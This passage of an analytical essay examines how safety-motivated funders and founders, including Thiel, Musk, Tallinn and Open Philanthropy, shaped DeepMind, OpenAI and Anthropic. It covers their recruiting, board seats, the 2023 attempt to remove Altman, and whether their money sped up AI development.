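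Mallaby's book is also the source for Musk's bragging to Page about his DeepMind shares. The story is believable because the two men were close. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* reports that Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, and that Page once said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. But Google had other ways to find DeepMind. Hinton, who owned a few DeepMind shares, started working at Google in 2013, and Eustace was already looking for AI teams to buy. Without Musk, Google would probably have noticed DeepMind within a year, though Facebook, which was also interested, might have bought it by then. Musk's boasting may have helped Google buy DeepMind, even though he wanted to buy it himself and Google was the buyer he most wanted to keep out.

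### How Altman came to start a lab

Thiel is also supposed to have encouraged Altman's interest in AGI by talking to him about DeepMind before OpenAI existed. Altman's emails support this only indirectly. In June 2015 he told Musk that Y Combinator had given Thiel a part-time role and that "at this point he's very involved", so the two men were in regular contact while Altman was planning his lab. Thiel's firm had made a large profit on DeepMind the year before, and he probably mentioned it. But the email doesn't show what they talked about, or whether it changed Altman's mind.

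Altman had plenty of sources on AI besides Thiel. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended *Superintelligence*, a book on the subject by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2023 tweet, he said that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Newspapers had also covered Google's purchase of DeepMind. Thiel could have given him a more useful account of how a few people with an odd plan had turned into a serious laboratory in three years. Even so, there was perhaps a nine in ten chance that, without Thiel's influence, Altman would have wanted to start an AI lab.

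Brockman had the same idea independently. When he was leaving the payments company Stripe, he told Altman he was thinking of "doing an AI thing", and Altman said he was too, according to Lopatto, who covered the 2026 trial for The Verge. They later went to a dinner in Menlo Park to talk about AGI. Musk arrived an hour late, and Altman drove Brockman home.

Musk tells a different story. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced OpenAI's existence to Page calling him a "specieist". According to Emirates 24/7, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said that would be fine as long as the AI survived. The story rests on Musk's word, although he had told it to his biographer Walter Isaacson well before the trial. It may explain why Musk agreed to help, but it can't explain why Altman approached him first. Altman wrote to him in May 2015,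 suggesting that somebody other than Google should build AI, and Musk replied only, "Probably worth a conversation".

DeepMind itself may also have spread the idea. Mallaby writes that Musk and Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans as guests at a meeting of its safety board, held at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

### Musk and OpenAI's first researchers

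Altman wrote in a June 2015 email that even if Musk had no time for the lab, it would probably help recruitment a great deal if he could be "publicly supportive". Musk seems to have hoped to stay in the background. But by November he had decided to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*.

OpenAI needed the help because its rivals could pay much more. The table compares what five researchers could earn elsewhere with what OpenAI was paying them. Most of the figures come from an email Brockman wrote in February 2016, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google's offer to Sutskever comes from WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and his OpenAI pay comes from the lab's 2016 tax filing.

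| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's pay or offer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million (Google) | $1.9 million |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | $275,000 plus stock |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook) | $175,000 plus a target bonus of $125,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google) | $275,000 plus stock |
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind), perhaps $300,000 | $275,000 plus stock |

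The stock was a 0.25% stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, worth about $260,000 at Brockman's valuation. It came through Altman, so he, like Musk, had something besides cash to offer. Even with the stock, Zaremba gave up a lot of money to join.

Sutskever was the most important hire. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that Sutskever and Brockman were the lab's "main leaders" in its early days and called Sutskever a "scientific visionary", according to *Achiam talked about the roles of Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever*. At the trial, Musk and Brockman each took credit for hiring Sutskever.

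Musk testified that he recruited Sutskever while Page and his Google co-founder, Sergey Brin, kept trying to persuade Sutskever to stay. Musk said that Page never spoke to him again, a story he had been telling for years. Fortune (2023) also credited Musk with persuading Sutskever to leave Google, and Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever—the OpenAI chief scientist who helped fire*, reported that Musk called it one of his toughest recruiting battles.

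Brockman testified that Sutskever repeatedly agreed to leave Google and then wavered. According to the Californian news site Local News Matters, Brockman pressed him for an answer as the announcement approached, and Sutskever agreed in a last-minute text message.

The emails from 11 December 2015, the day of the announcement, fit Brockman's account of the ending. That morning Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a "solid yes". At 12:15, a little over an hour before the news was due out, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. So Musk did not get the final yes himself. But he said that recruiting was his top priority and offered to call anyone who was uncertain "personally too", which may mean that he had already called Sutskever. Both men could easily have been telling the truth about their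 own part, since Sutskever had wavered for weeks and may have needed several people to persuade him, each of whom would remember his own conversation as the one that worked.

Musk's involvement also put Sutskever off. He wrote to Brockman that Musk might spend half a day a week with them, that the work could become very stressful, and that "since he'll be bankrolling it", it would be hard to stop. Sutskever joined anyway, for less than a third of Google's offer. He could hardly have been after a fortune, because OpenAI was then a non-profit. (His stake in its commercial arm was worth about $7 billion by 2026.)

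Without Musk, Sutskever would perhaps have been as likely to stay at Google as to join OpenAI. Altman and Brockman could have offered him the same colleagues and the same purpose, but they would have had trouble matching Musk's promise of money, which made leaving Google less risky. Other recruits probably cared more about who else was joining. Lopatto mentions a story from before the launch in which the group enjoyed their conversation so much that they didn't notice they had been sitting in traffic for an hour and a half. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, some of them might have stayed in their jobs too, so by helping to recruit him, Musk may have helped to recruit several others.

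Musk also had useful contacts in the computer industry. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, and Huang promised it one of the first. OpenAI could have bought one later without Musk, so he mainly helped it get the machine sooner. Musk also testified that only he could get Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to pick up the phone. That claim is weaker, because in August 2016 Altman told Musk that he, Altman, had already negotiated a gift of computing power worth $50 million. Musk said he would call Nadella once the terms were decent.

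Musk later hired people away from OpenAI. In June 2017 he hired Andrej Karpathy, one of its founding researchers, for Tesla, and wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". When he left the board the following February, he planned to move three or four more people. Altman testified that Musk had "demotivated" some of OpenAI's most important researchers, Lopatto and Field reported, and that staff wondered whether he would try to take revenge. But Altman was defending himself against a lawsuit, and Sutskever at least seems to have admired Musk. On New Year's Day 2018 Sutskever called him "the most overwhelmingly competent person in the world". Musk probably helped OpenAI's recruitment a great deal in the first few months, and from 2017 on made it harder for OpenAI to keep people.

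### Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's reputation influenced a smaller group. Few people at Google would have changed jobs because of one of its grants, but many effective altruists relied on its judgement about which organisations made AI safer. In 2017, Ben Hoffman worried that they would take its $30 million grant to OpenAI as a recommendation. Some of the grant's defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum have since shared this worry. One wrote that the grant may have been Open Philanthropy's best, but that its main drawback was being seen as a recommendation, because effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI could have sped up its research.

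The same defender didn't think the grant had brought in most of those people. The timing supports this in at least two cases, since Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. People considering a job there would probably have paid more attention to those two than to a page on a grantmaker's website. OpenAI also reported 52 employees for 2016 and 99 for 2017, and a lab growing that fast would have hired some effective altruists whoever funded it.

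The grant might have most swayed people with no friends at OpenAI, who had to judge the lab by what well-informed outsiders did. Some of them surely noticed that Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund it. Nobody knows how many then applied. On the terms Brockman was offering in early 2016, $10 million would have paid about 33 researchers for a year, so the endorsement would have had to attract a lot of people to match the money in headcount. But even with the money, OpenAI couldn't simply hire people who cared about safety and were also good at machine learning, because there were very few of them in 2017. Five such recruits could easily have mattered more to OpenAI than $10 million, for better or worse.

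### Tallinn's doubts, and the cost of seeming to approve

Anthropic could name Tallinn and Moskovitz as investors when recruiting people who were worried about AI. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that it was plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped with the first hires, "but that's unclear to me". He has a reason to play this down, since a bigger effect would make him more responsible for the company. Still, his doubt seems right for the founding team, who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI and knew far more about him than they could learn from Tallinn's investment. The investors' names could have mattered more to the next few dozen recruits, especially anyone in the safety community who was unsure whether it needed another AGI lab. If the whole community had publicly opposed Anthropic, as one critic wished it had, some of those recruits would probably have turned the job down.

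An endorsement can also have drawbacks for the backer. People assume that an investor approves of the company, and the investor may then find it awkward to criticise it. Tallinn's critic made both points, and Tallinn agreed. He said the risk of seeming to approve had made him hesitate, as it had Wei Dai, who decided not to invest. He also said he had discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky. Tallinn invested anyway, and said in 2025 that a world in which he had refused didn't look obviously better to him.

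The critic suggested that investors with doubts should publish them before investing, so that engineers thinking of applying would know what to watch for. Investors could then keep their shares while endorsing the company less strongly. But founders who can choose their investors may turn down one who has publicly listed complaints. An investor could instead publish the list straight after the deal closed, which would be nearly as useful to applicants.

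Tallinn has publicly called for a halt to AI training even though he owns shares in the company. But he is a billionaire and risks little by annoying it. The pressure to stay quiet is probably stronger on people who depend on its backers for grants or introductions, and it is hard to tell when they withhold criticism.

Musk worried about how his association with OpenAI affected his own reputation. In July 2016, when he feared that none of his donations had reached OpenAI, he wrote, "My credibility is at stake here". In January 2018 he told the other founders that unless OpenAI changed, he would "publicly reduce my association" with it, because he didn't want people to overestimate his influence. A backer who leaves publicly can take back some of his endorsement, but only after it has already helped recruit researchers.

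### Why each link in a chain looks decisive

The people in the chain from Yudkowsky to Google were not necessarily indispensable, though they can seem so in hindsight. If any of them had kept quiet, the news would not have travelled by that route, but it might have travelled by another.

Suppose that a chain needs five introductions, each with an even chance of happening. The whole chain has a chance of only 1 in 32, so when it succeeds it looks like a series of lucky accidents. But suppose there were 50 separate chains that could have led a large company to DeepMind. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

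1 − (31/32)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.80

so a sale was likely from the beginning. Whichever chain succeeded, a historian could follow it back and find five people who each seemed to have made the sale happen.

The real chains overlapped, and there were surely fewer than 50. Nosek, Thiel and Musk all knew one another, so a falling-out among them could have closed several routes at once. A link matters most when the other routes run through the same person. In 2010 almost every route to large sums for AGI ran through Thiel. An introduction to him therefore mattered much more than an introduction to Page did in 2013, when Google could have heard about DeepMind through Hinton, a published paper or Facebook's interest.

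## Whether funders gained a say over safety

A well-timed introduction can help start a lab, but it doesn't give the person who made it a say in what the lab does five years later. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy wanted a lasting say because they expected the most dangerous decisions to come once AI was much more capable. Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board, Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's, and Tallinn argued for appointing a director he trusted to Anthropic's. By the end of 2026, all three directors had left.

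### How a funder's rights can end

Issuing new shares to other investors reduces a shareholder's share of the votes, and selling the whole company ends the shareholder's voting rights. A board seat isn't diluted in the same way, but the funder may lose it if the director quits or has a conflict of interest. A right to choose the director is more useful, because the funder can then name a replacement. That right has to be in a contract or the company's charter, since the other directors can ignore an informal understanding.

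Sellers of a company can also set conditions, for instance that the buyer won't use its technology in weapons. But they no longer have votes after the sale, so they can enforce the conditions only by suing or, if they still work there, by threatening to leave. Informal access is the easiest kind of influence to get, but it lasts only as long as both sides want to keep talking. Karnofsky had this access at OpenAI before he had a vote, because he lived with two of its researchers.

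### DeepMind's promises from Google

As a director of DeepMind, Tallinn could ask about the lab's safety work and argue for more of it. He couldn't outvote the founders, and his fund's small stake gave him little leverage beyond his board seat. There is no public record of a decision he changed. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 ended his role, since the lab no longer had outside investors for him to represent.

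The founders gained more say over safety from the sale than Tallinn did. Google agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for weapons, and to set up a board to oversee the safety and ethics of its work. Facebook also wanted DeepMind's researchers, so Google had good reason to accept these terms. It isn't clear whether Tallinn had any part in securing them.

The oversight board soon ran into trouble because Musk and Reid Hoffman both backed OpenAI after the board met at SpaceX. This was partly bad luck, but anyone who knew enough about AGI to oversee DeepMind, and was rich enough not to depend on Google, was also well placed to fund a rival. The board doesn't seem to have met again.

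Hassabis and Suleyman's later attempt to make DeepMind independent again had little chance of success. Hoffman's $1 billion pledge would have covered only about a year of research. They would then have needed another very large funder, which might well have wanted control too. In any case, Google owned all the shares and could refuse.

The ban on military use didn't last either. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in 2026, said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders could once have threatened to leave over something like this. But Suleyman had already left, and in August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google described this as an expanded role.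 Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend".

### Karnofsky's years on OpenAI's board

Karnofsky had a more definite safety role at OpenAI than Tallinn had at DeepMind. He and one other director were to oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with outside groups that studied AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

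Very little is publicly known about what Karnofsky achieved. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Someone else recalled Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, mentioning good changes that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This is weak evidence because it is secondhand and Cotra worked for the funder.

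One admirer of the grant pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board almost two years earlier, so any link to him is weak. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. A critic noted that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 total would be 0.06% of its 2027 total.

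Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* uses tax filings and archived web pages to identify the directors. The table shows how many there were at five points in time.

| Date | Directors | Votes needed for a majority | Director with a past or present job at Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | 4 | Karnofsky |
| February 2018, after Musk left | 4 | 3 | Karnofsky |
| End of 2020 | 8 | 5 | Karnofsky |
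| End of 2021 | 9 | 5 | Helen Toner |
| November 2023, before Altman's dismissal | 6 | 4 | Helen Toner |

Karnofsky had one of four votes on OpenAI's board for a few weeks in 2018, but only one of eight by the end of 2020. He was probably still a director when a group of researchers first tried to remove Altman. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the programmer Willison quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist who went on to form Anthropic, presumably Dario Amodei, had gone to the board with colleagues to push Altman out. They left after the attempt failed. Amodei was the brother of Karnofsky's partner, but nothing public shows how Karnofsky responded to the attempt.

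Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to run Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic had existed since the start of that year, so he stayed for several months despite the conflict. Open Philanthropy lost its director because of the same ties that had given him easy access to OpenAI in 2017.

Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University and had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to take over a permanent seat. A reader corrected him, writing that the deal for the seat had covered only three years. By this account, Open Philanthropy had no right to a seat by 2021, and Karnofsky could recommend Toner but couldn't make the other directors accept her. This fits the grant better, since its payments also ran for three years.

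### The attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in November 2018. McCauley and Toner both advised a research centre on AI governance that got most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

Toner testified at trial in 2026 that the board's revolt began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She said the directors acted because of a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, rather than any one action. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg. So there is no sign that Open Philanthropy started the revolt, and the directors weren't enforcing a particular safety rule. But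 a board can't oversee safety if the chief executive doesn't tell it what the lab is doing, and Toner had learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

The board had also shrunk from nine members to six. Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had all left earlier in 2023, and the remaining directors couldn't agree on replacements. The four votes to dismiss Altman would not have been a majority of nine. Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. On a simple count, though, Altman would still have lost by four votes to three with one more supporter, and would have needed two more to survive.

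Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The Mendocino Voice reported that McCauley resigned after Altman's reinstatement. Toner and Sutskever also lost their seats. Of the four board members who had voted against Altman, only D'Angelo stayed.

People who think the grant bought real influence can point to Toner's vote to remove Altman. Four directors voted to remove him, and all four votes were needed. Toner probably wouldn't have been a director in 2023 if the grant hadn't put Karnofsky on the board in 2017. Probably few other grants have come as close to changing who ran a major company.

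OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep him out. The employees could leave for Microsoft, and a non-profit board without its researchers or its main investor would have controlled very little. By then Open Philanthropy seems to have been a bystander. It had no contract to enforce, and its $30 million was tiny next to Microsoft's $13 billion.

Others go further and argue that the episode left OpenAI's board less concerned with safety. The day after the dismissal, one effective altruist worried that Altman and Brockman would either start a less careful lab or come back and remove the safety-minded directors. The second happened within days. The following May, after several of its safety researchers had left, OpenAI disbanded their team, and Fortune (2024) wrote that this left control with "Altman and his allies".

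This view is right about the outcome, but it may overstate how much influence the directors squandered. Toner had praised Anthropic in October 2023, and Altman was already saying she should go. Nothing protected her seat, so she might have lost it within a few months anyway. The directors could use the influence that began with the grant to start a crisis, but they had far too little of it to win.

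After the directors failed to remove Altman, Musk asked a court to remove him and Brockman and to reverse OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley were among the witnesses. Musk lost because he had missed the deadline for suing. He had given OpenAI more than Open Philanthropy had, but he had no formal say after he left the board in 2018.

### Why Tallinn thought his plan had failed

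Tallinn could probably have had a seat on Anthropic's board in 2021. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had once run Yudkowsky's institute, because he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser knew the subject well and could give the board more time than Tallinn, who had invested in over 100 companies. Muehlhauser joined the board but stepped down in 2024 to concentrate on his job at Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn had no evident right to name a successor.

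By then Tallinn had lost faith in this kind of influence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. None of the labs he had funded signed it. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He complained that people at the labs were worried in private but publicly avoided "any steps that would address the issue".

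Anthropic's missing signature does not prove that Tallinn had no influence. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company never signs petitions. A pause by one lab might also have mainly helped its competitors, so a director who cared about safety could reasonably have voted against it. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was the most careful of the labs, and praised its work on training models to follow written principles.

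But he most wanted the labs to slow down, and his investments hadn't brought that any closer. He concluded that governments should limit the computing power used to train new models. Anthropic's position has not changed much since. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company is unwilling to slow down by itself and thinks the whole industry would have to do so together.

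### Who elects Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, now elects most of the company's directors. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. They hold no shares, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors.

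The trustees are independent of Tallinn and Moskovitz too. Neither has any known right to choose a trustee. There is a looser connection through Shah, who used to be managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director shortly before the stock-market listing. The last column is based on the share rights in Anthropic's securities filing.

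| Seats | Directors in October 2026 | Who elected them | Who elects them after the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The trust | The trust |
| 2 | Dario and Daniela Amodei | Holders of common shares | All voting shareholders, but the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital | Investors with voting preferred shares | All voting shareholders, but the founders have 50.1% of the votes |

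Investors usually buy preferred shares while a company is private. Before the listing, Anthropic's investors could elect one of its seven directors, but now they can't elect any without the founders' help. Tallinn owns a little under 1% of the company. If all his shares carry votes, he has roughly half a percent of the votes for three of the seats and no vote for the other four.

The trust is less powerful than its four seats suggest. One had been vacant since May 2026, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie, so the trust lacked a working majority for several months, though it could have fixed this by filling the seat.

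The founders and employees also have a check on the trust. When the trust appoints one particular director of its four, or dismisses him without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of the employees, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which follows a report by TechCrunch. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on this committee. The founders' three directors and one whom the employees prefer would make four, a majority. Mowshowitz therefore concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the staff are on their side.

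After OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic might understandably want this check, because a board that dismisses a popular chief executive against the staff's wishes may lose the staff too. But the check is weakest in the most important case, when founders and employees agree on something dangerous. They would probably all own shares that gained from it.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. None of its present members made a career in alignment research, which supports this view. They might still ask good questions and take expert advice, and Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reports that they advise management on decisions about AI's risks. Outsiders have had trouble judging how strong the trust is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls it opaque, and the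 agreement that governs it was still unpublished in early October. There is no known case of the trust stopping the founders from doing something they wanted.

### Which rights survived

The trust's shares and the founders' special share have no economic value, and they keep their power however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Founders Fund had no shares like these at DeepMind, and no early funder has any at Anthropic.

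The newest investors also have few votes. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but some have another kind of leverage, because a lab can ignore a small shareholder more easily than a company that provides its computers. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026, also supplies it with computing equipment and offers to lend it money, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

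Tallinn and Moskovitz could have made their 2021 investments conditional on a permanent right of this kind, such as the power to appoint one trustee, but there is no sign that they asked for one. Their main contribution to Anthropic's governance may have been not objecting to the founders' plans. A venture capitalist might have resisted giving a majority of the board to people with no money in the company.

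Karnofsky joined Anthropic as an employee in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for what safeguards it needs as its models become more dangerous (Fortune, 2025). The job, which didn't depend on a grant, probably gives him a more direct say over safety than the one vote in eight that came with a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

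## Whether safety-motivated money made AI arrive sooner

The funders who feared AGI ended up with little say over the labs that spent their money. Critics conclude that these funders did harm, because funding labs that were trying to build AGI made it arrive sooner.

The charge is that money from safety-motivated funders made the labs bigger, the bigger labs made AI more capable, and rival companies noticed and sped up too, which left less time to learn how to make AGI safe. A lab far enough ahead could bring AGI closer even if rivals didn't react, but most of the large estimates of the speedup depend on the assumption that they did.

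The money made much more difference to some labs than to others. DeepMind would probably have started a year or two later without Thiel, whereas OpenAI would probably have spent only several million dollars less without Open Philanthropy.

The journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI describes how rivals reacted after the company opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. DeepMind put more resources into language models. Jeff Dean, the head of research at Google, urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT came out. Researchers at Facebook asked for more computers, but their superiors showed little interest. So GPT-3 impressed researchers, but it took a popular product to persuade the executives who controlled the money.

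Some people at OpenAI thought it was safer to start early and scale up gradually, to avoid a "hardware overhang". Chips improve every year whether or not anyone trains large models on them, so if the labs hold back for a while, somebody can later scale up very suddenly. Paul Christiano later guessed that the benefit of starting early outweighed all the extra safety work people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. He had worked at OpenAI, so he had some reason to think well of its early progress. His argument also assumes that the labs have little effect on the supply of chips, but chip companies make more when labs buy more, and Nvidia expanded production after ChatGPT.

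### Computers, staff, competition and excitement

A funder can speed up AI by paying for computers and salaries, attracting skilled staff, adding a competitor, or helping to set off public excitement.

OpenAI's donors paid for few of the computers that made it famous. It trained GPT-3 on a Microsoft machine with 10,000 of the best chips available, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. The donors kept the lab open until Microsoft invested. FTX paid for Anthropic's computers more directly. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it would need $1 billion over 18 months to build its next big model. FTX's $500 million would have covered nine months of that plan, although Anthropic had probably spent a good part of it by then.

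Staff may have mattered more than money. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that effective altruists and people with similar motives who worked at OpenAI had made advanced AI arrive six months to three years sooner. The commenter thought the effect of Open Philanthropy's money was tiny by comparison. Most people the commenter had talked to thought the staff had sped up AI by less than the commenter guessed.

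Some evidence supports the estimate. Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Hao writes that he insisted on using all 10,000 chips at once when some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually. She also reports that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI. In April 2019 a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, and he liked it just enough to let the deal go ahead. If her account is right, a handful of employees helped bring in 33 times as much money as Open Philanthropy gave.

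Even a small share of such a large effect would be significant. If Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI accounted for 5% of it, by leading people to join or stay, the grant would have brought AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks through staff alone. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows how critics can object to the grant while accepting that the money itself did little.

Tallinn called the founding of Anthropic "proliferation" because he worried about adding a competitor. He told Semafor that Anthropic was working on something dangerous and that he wasn't sure anyone should be. At first, Anthropic may have slowed its main rival, OpenAI, which lost several of the people who had built GPT-3. The case that Anthropic sped up AI is stronger for later years, when it had its own products and competed for customers.

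Revenue gives a rough idea of the later effect. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computers. But without Anthropic, many of its customers would have bought from OpenAI or Google, so only part of its growth is new money for the field.

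Anthropic may also have inadvertently set off the excitement over ChatGPT. According to Mallaby, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot. Until then the leading labs had been fairly cautious about releases, but Mallaby thinks they had little reason to stay that way once the public had taken to ChatGPT. Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

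If the story is true, Anthropic's existence made the race start earlier, though probably not by much, even while Anthropic was holding back its own chatbot. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better model, in March 2023, and a chatbot built on it would surely have caused a sensation. So the rumour may have brought the boom forward by three or four months, and AGI by less, since the labs would have kept working in the meantime.

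### The "moderate accelerationists" post

The critic who questioned Tallinn in 2025 about Anthropic's first round had just published the fullest version of the charge in a long LessWrong post. The critic argued that eight people who had worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic had behaved as "moderate accelerationists", because they scaled up GPT in the name of safety and then started a rival that competed on capabilities. The critic thought these two acts had taken away so much time that nothing else the group did could make up for it, and guessed that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

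According to Hao, Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the results immediately, using its lead to make the models safe before a less careful company caught up. The plan depended on secrecy, but OpenAI helped others catch up by publishing papers on how performance improves with scale and on how it built GPT-3. Within months it was also selling access to the model, apparently sooner than Amodei had wanted.

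The critic's largest claim is that no other company would have done the same work soon. Hao supports this, concluding that not even Google or DeepMind was willing to spend huge sums on scaling before ChatGPT. But Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, and had described a chatbot, Meena, in January 2020. Better chips were also making large models cheaper each year. Without OpenAI, a popular chatbot might well have come a year or two later, but a delay of five years is hard to believe.

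The post discusses researchers more than funders, but it claims Open Philanthropy's grant kept OpenAI afloat after Musk left. That is probably too strong, since other donors were already helping that winter.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic. The employee had written a list of events that would be reasons to quit, and said none of them had happened. The reply sounds honest, but it gives few details that a reader could check.

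Another reader argued more generally that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on capabilities, the main result is that the people who do the work worry less, and any slowdown is a smaller side effect. This reader conceded that GPT-3 had sped up AI development with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought it was better for large language models to come early, while chips were weaker. The critic answered that the boom had brought much more investment in chips, and admitted having no sound way to model the result. The reader accepted the point about chips but still expected an early start to give people more time with each generation of models.

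A participant in the discussion also reported that Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's funders, had earnestly believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. When the participant raised this with several employees, some said it had never been an explicit commitment, though it may have been the company's strategy for a while. Anthropic's statement in March 2023 was vaguer than a promise. The company said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities.

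By then Anthropic was already telling investors about a model ten times as capable as any on the market. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and claimed that it beat competing models on several tests. One effective altruist called this ordinary advertising and thought that a slight lead on selected tests, a year after GPT-4, could hardly have sped up the race much. Another replied that the perception of a lead could matter more than the lead itself. If Moskovitz invested in 2021 on the understanding that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, he misjudged what his money would help build.

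### Trading a little time for more safety work

Some of the grant's defenders accept that it sped up OpenAI but think it was worth it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic suggested that the grant could be harmful even if it contributed only 0.001% to the race. The commenter who had made the estimate about staff replied that a 0.001% speed-up would be an amazingly good trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though the commenter thought the true speed-up was far larger. The critic then said that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up might outweigh the benefit of that 5%, but was unsure and open to persuasion.

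If AGI was ten years away when Open Philanthropy made the grant, 0.001% of that time is 53 minutes and 0.1% is less than four days. Six months to three years is 5% to 30% of the ten years.

A rough calculation shows how much sooner AGI could arrive before the lost safety work outweighed the gain. Suppose that OpenAI averaged 400 staff over those ten years, and that "5% more focused" means moving 20 of them to alignment. That adds 200 person-years of safety work. Suppose also that 1,000 people in the world work on AI safety just before AGI arrives. Bringing AGI forward by a year then loses 1,000 person-years, so bringing it forward by a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks, cancels the gain. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, a speedup of four days would lose far less safety work than was gained, and a speedup of six months would lose much more.

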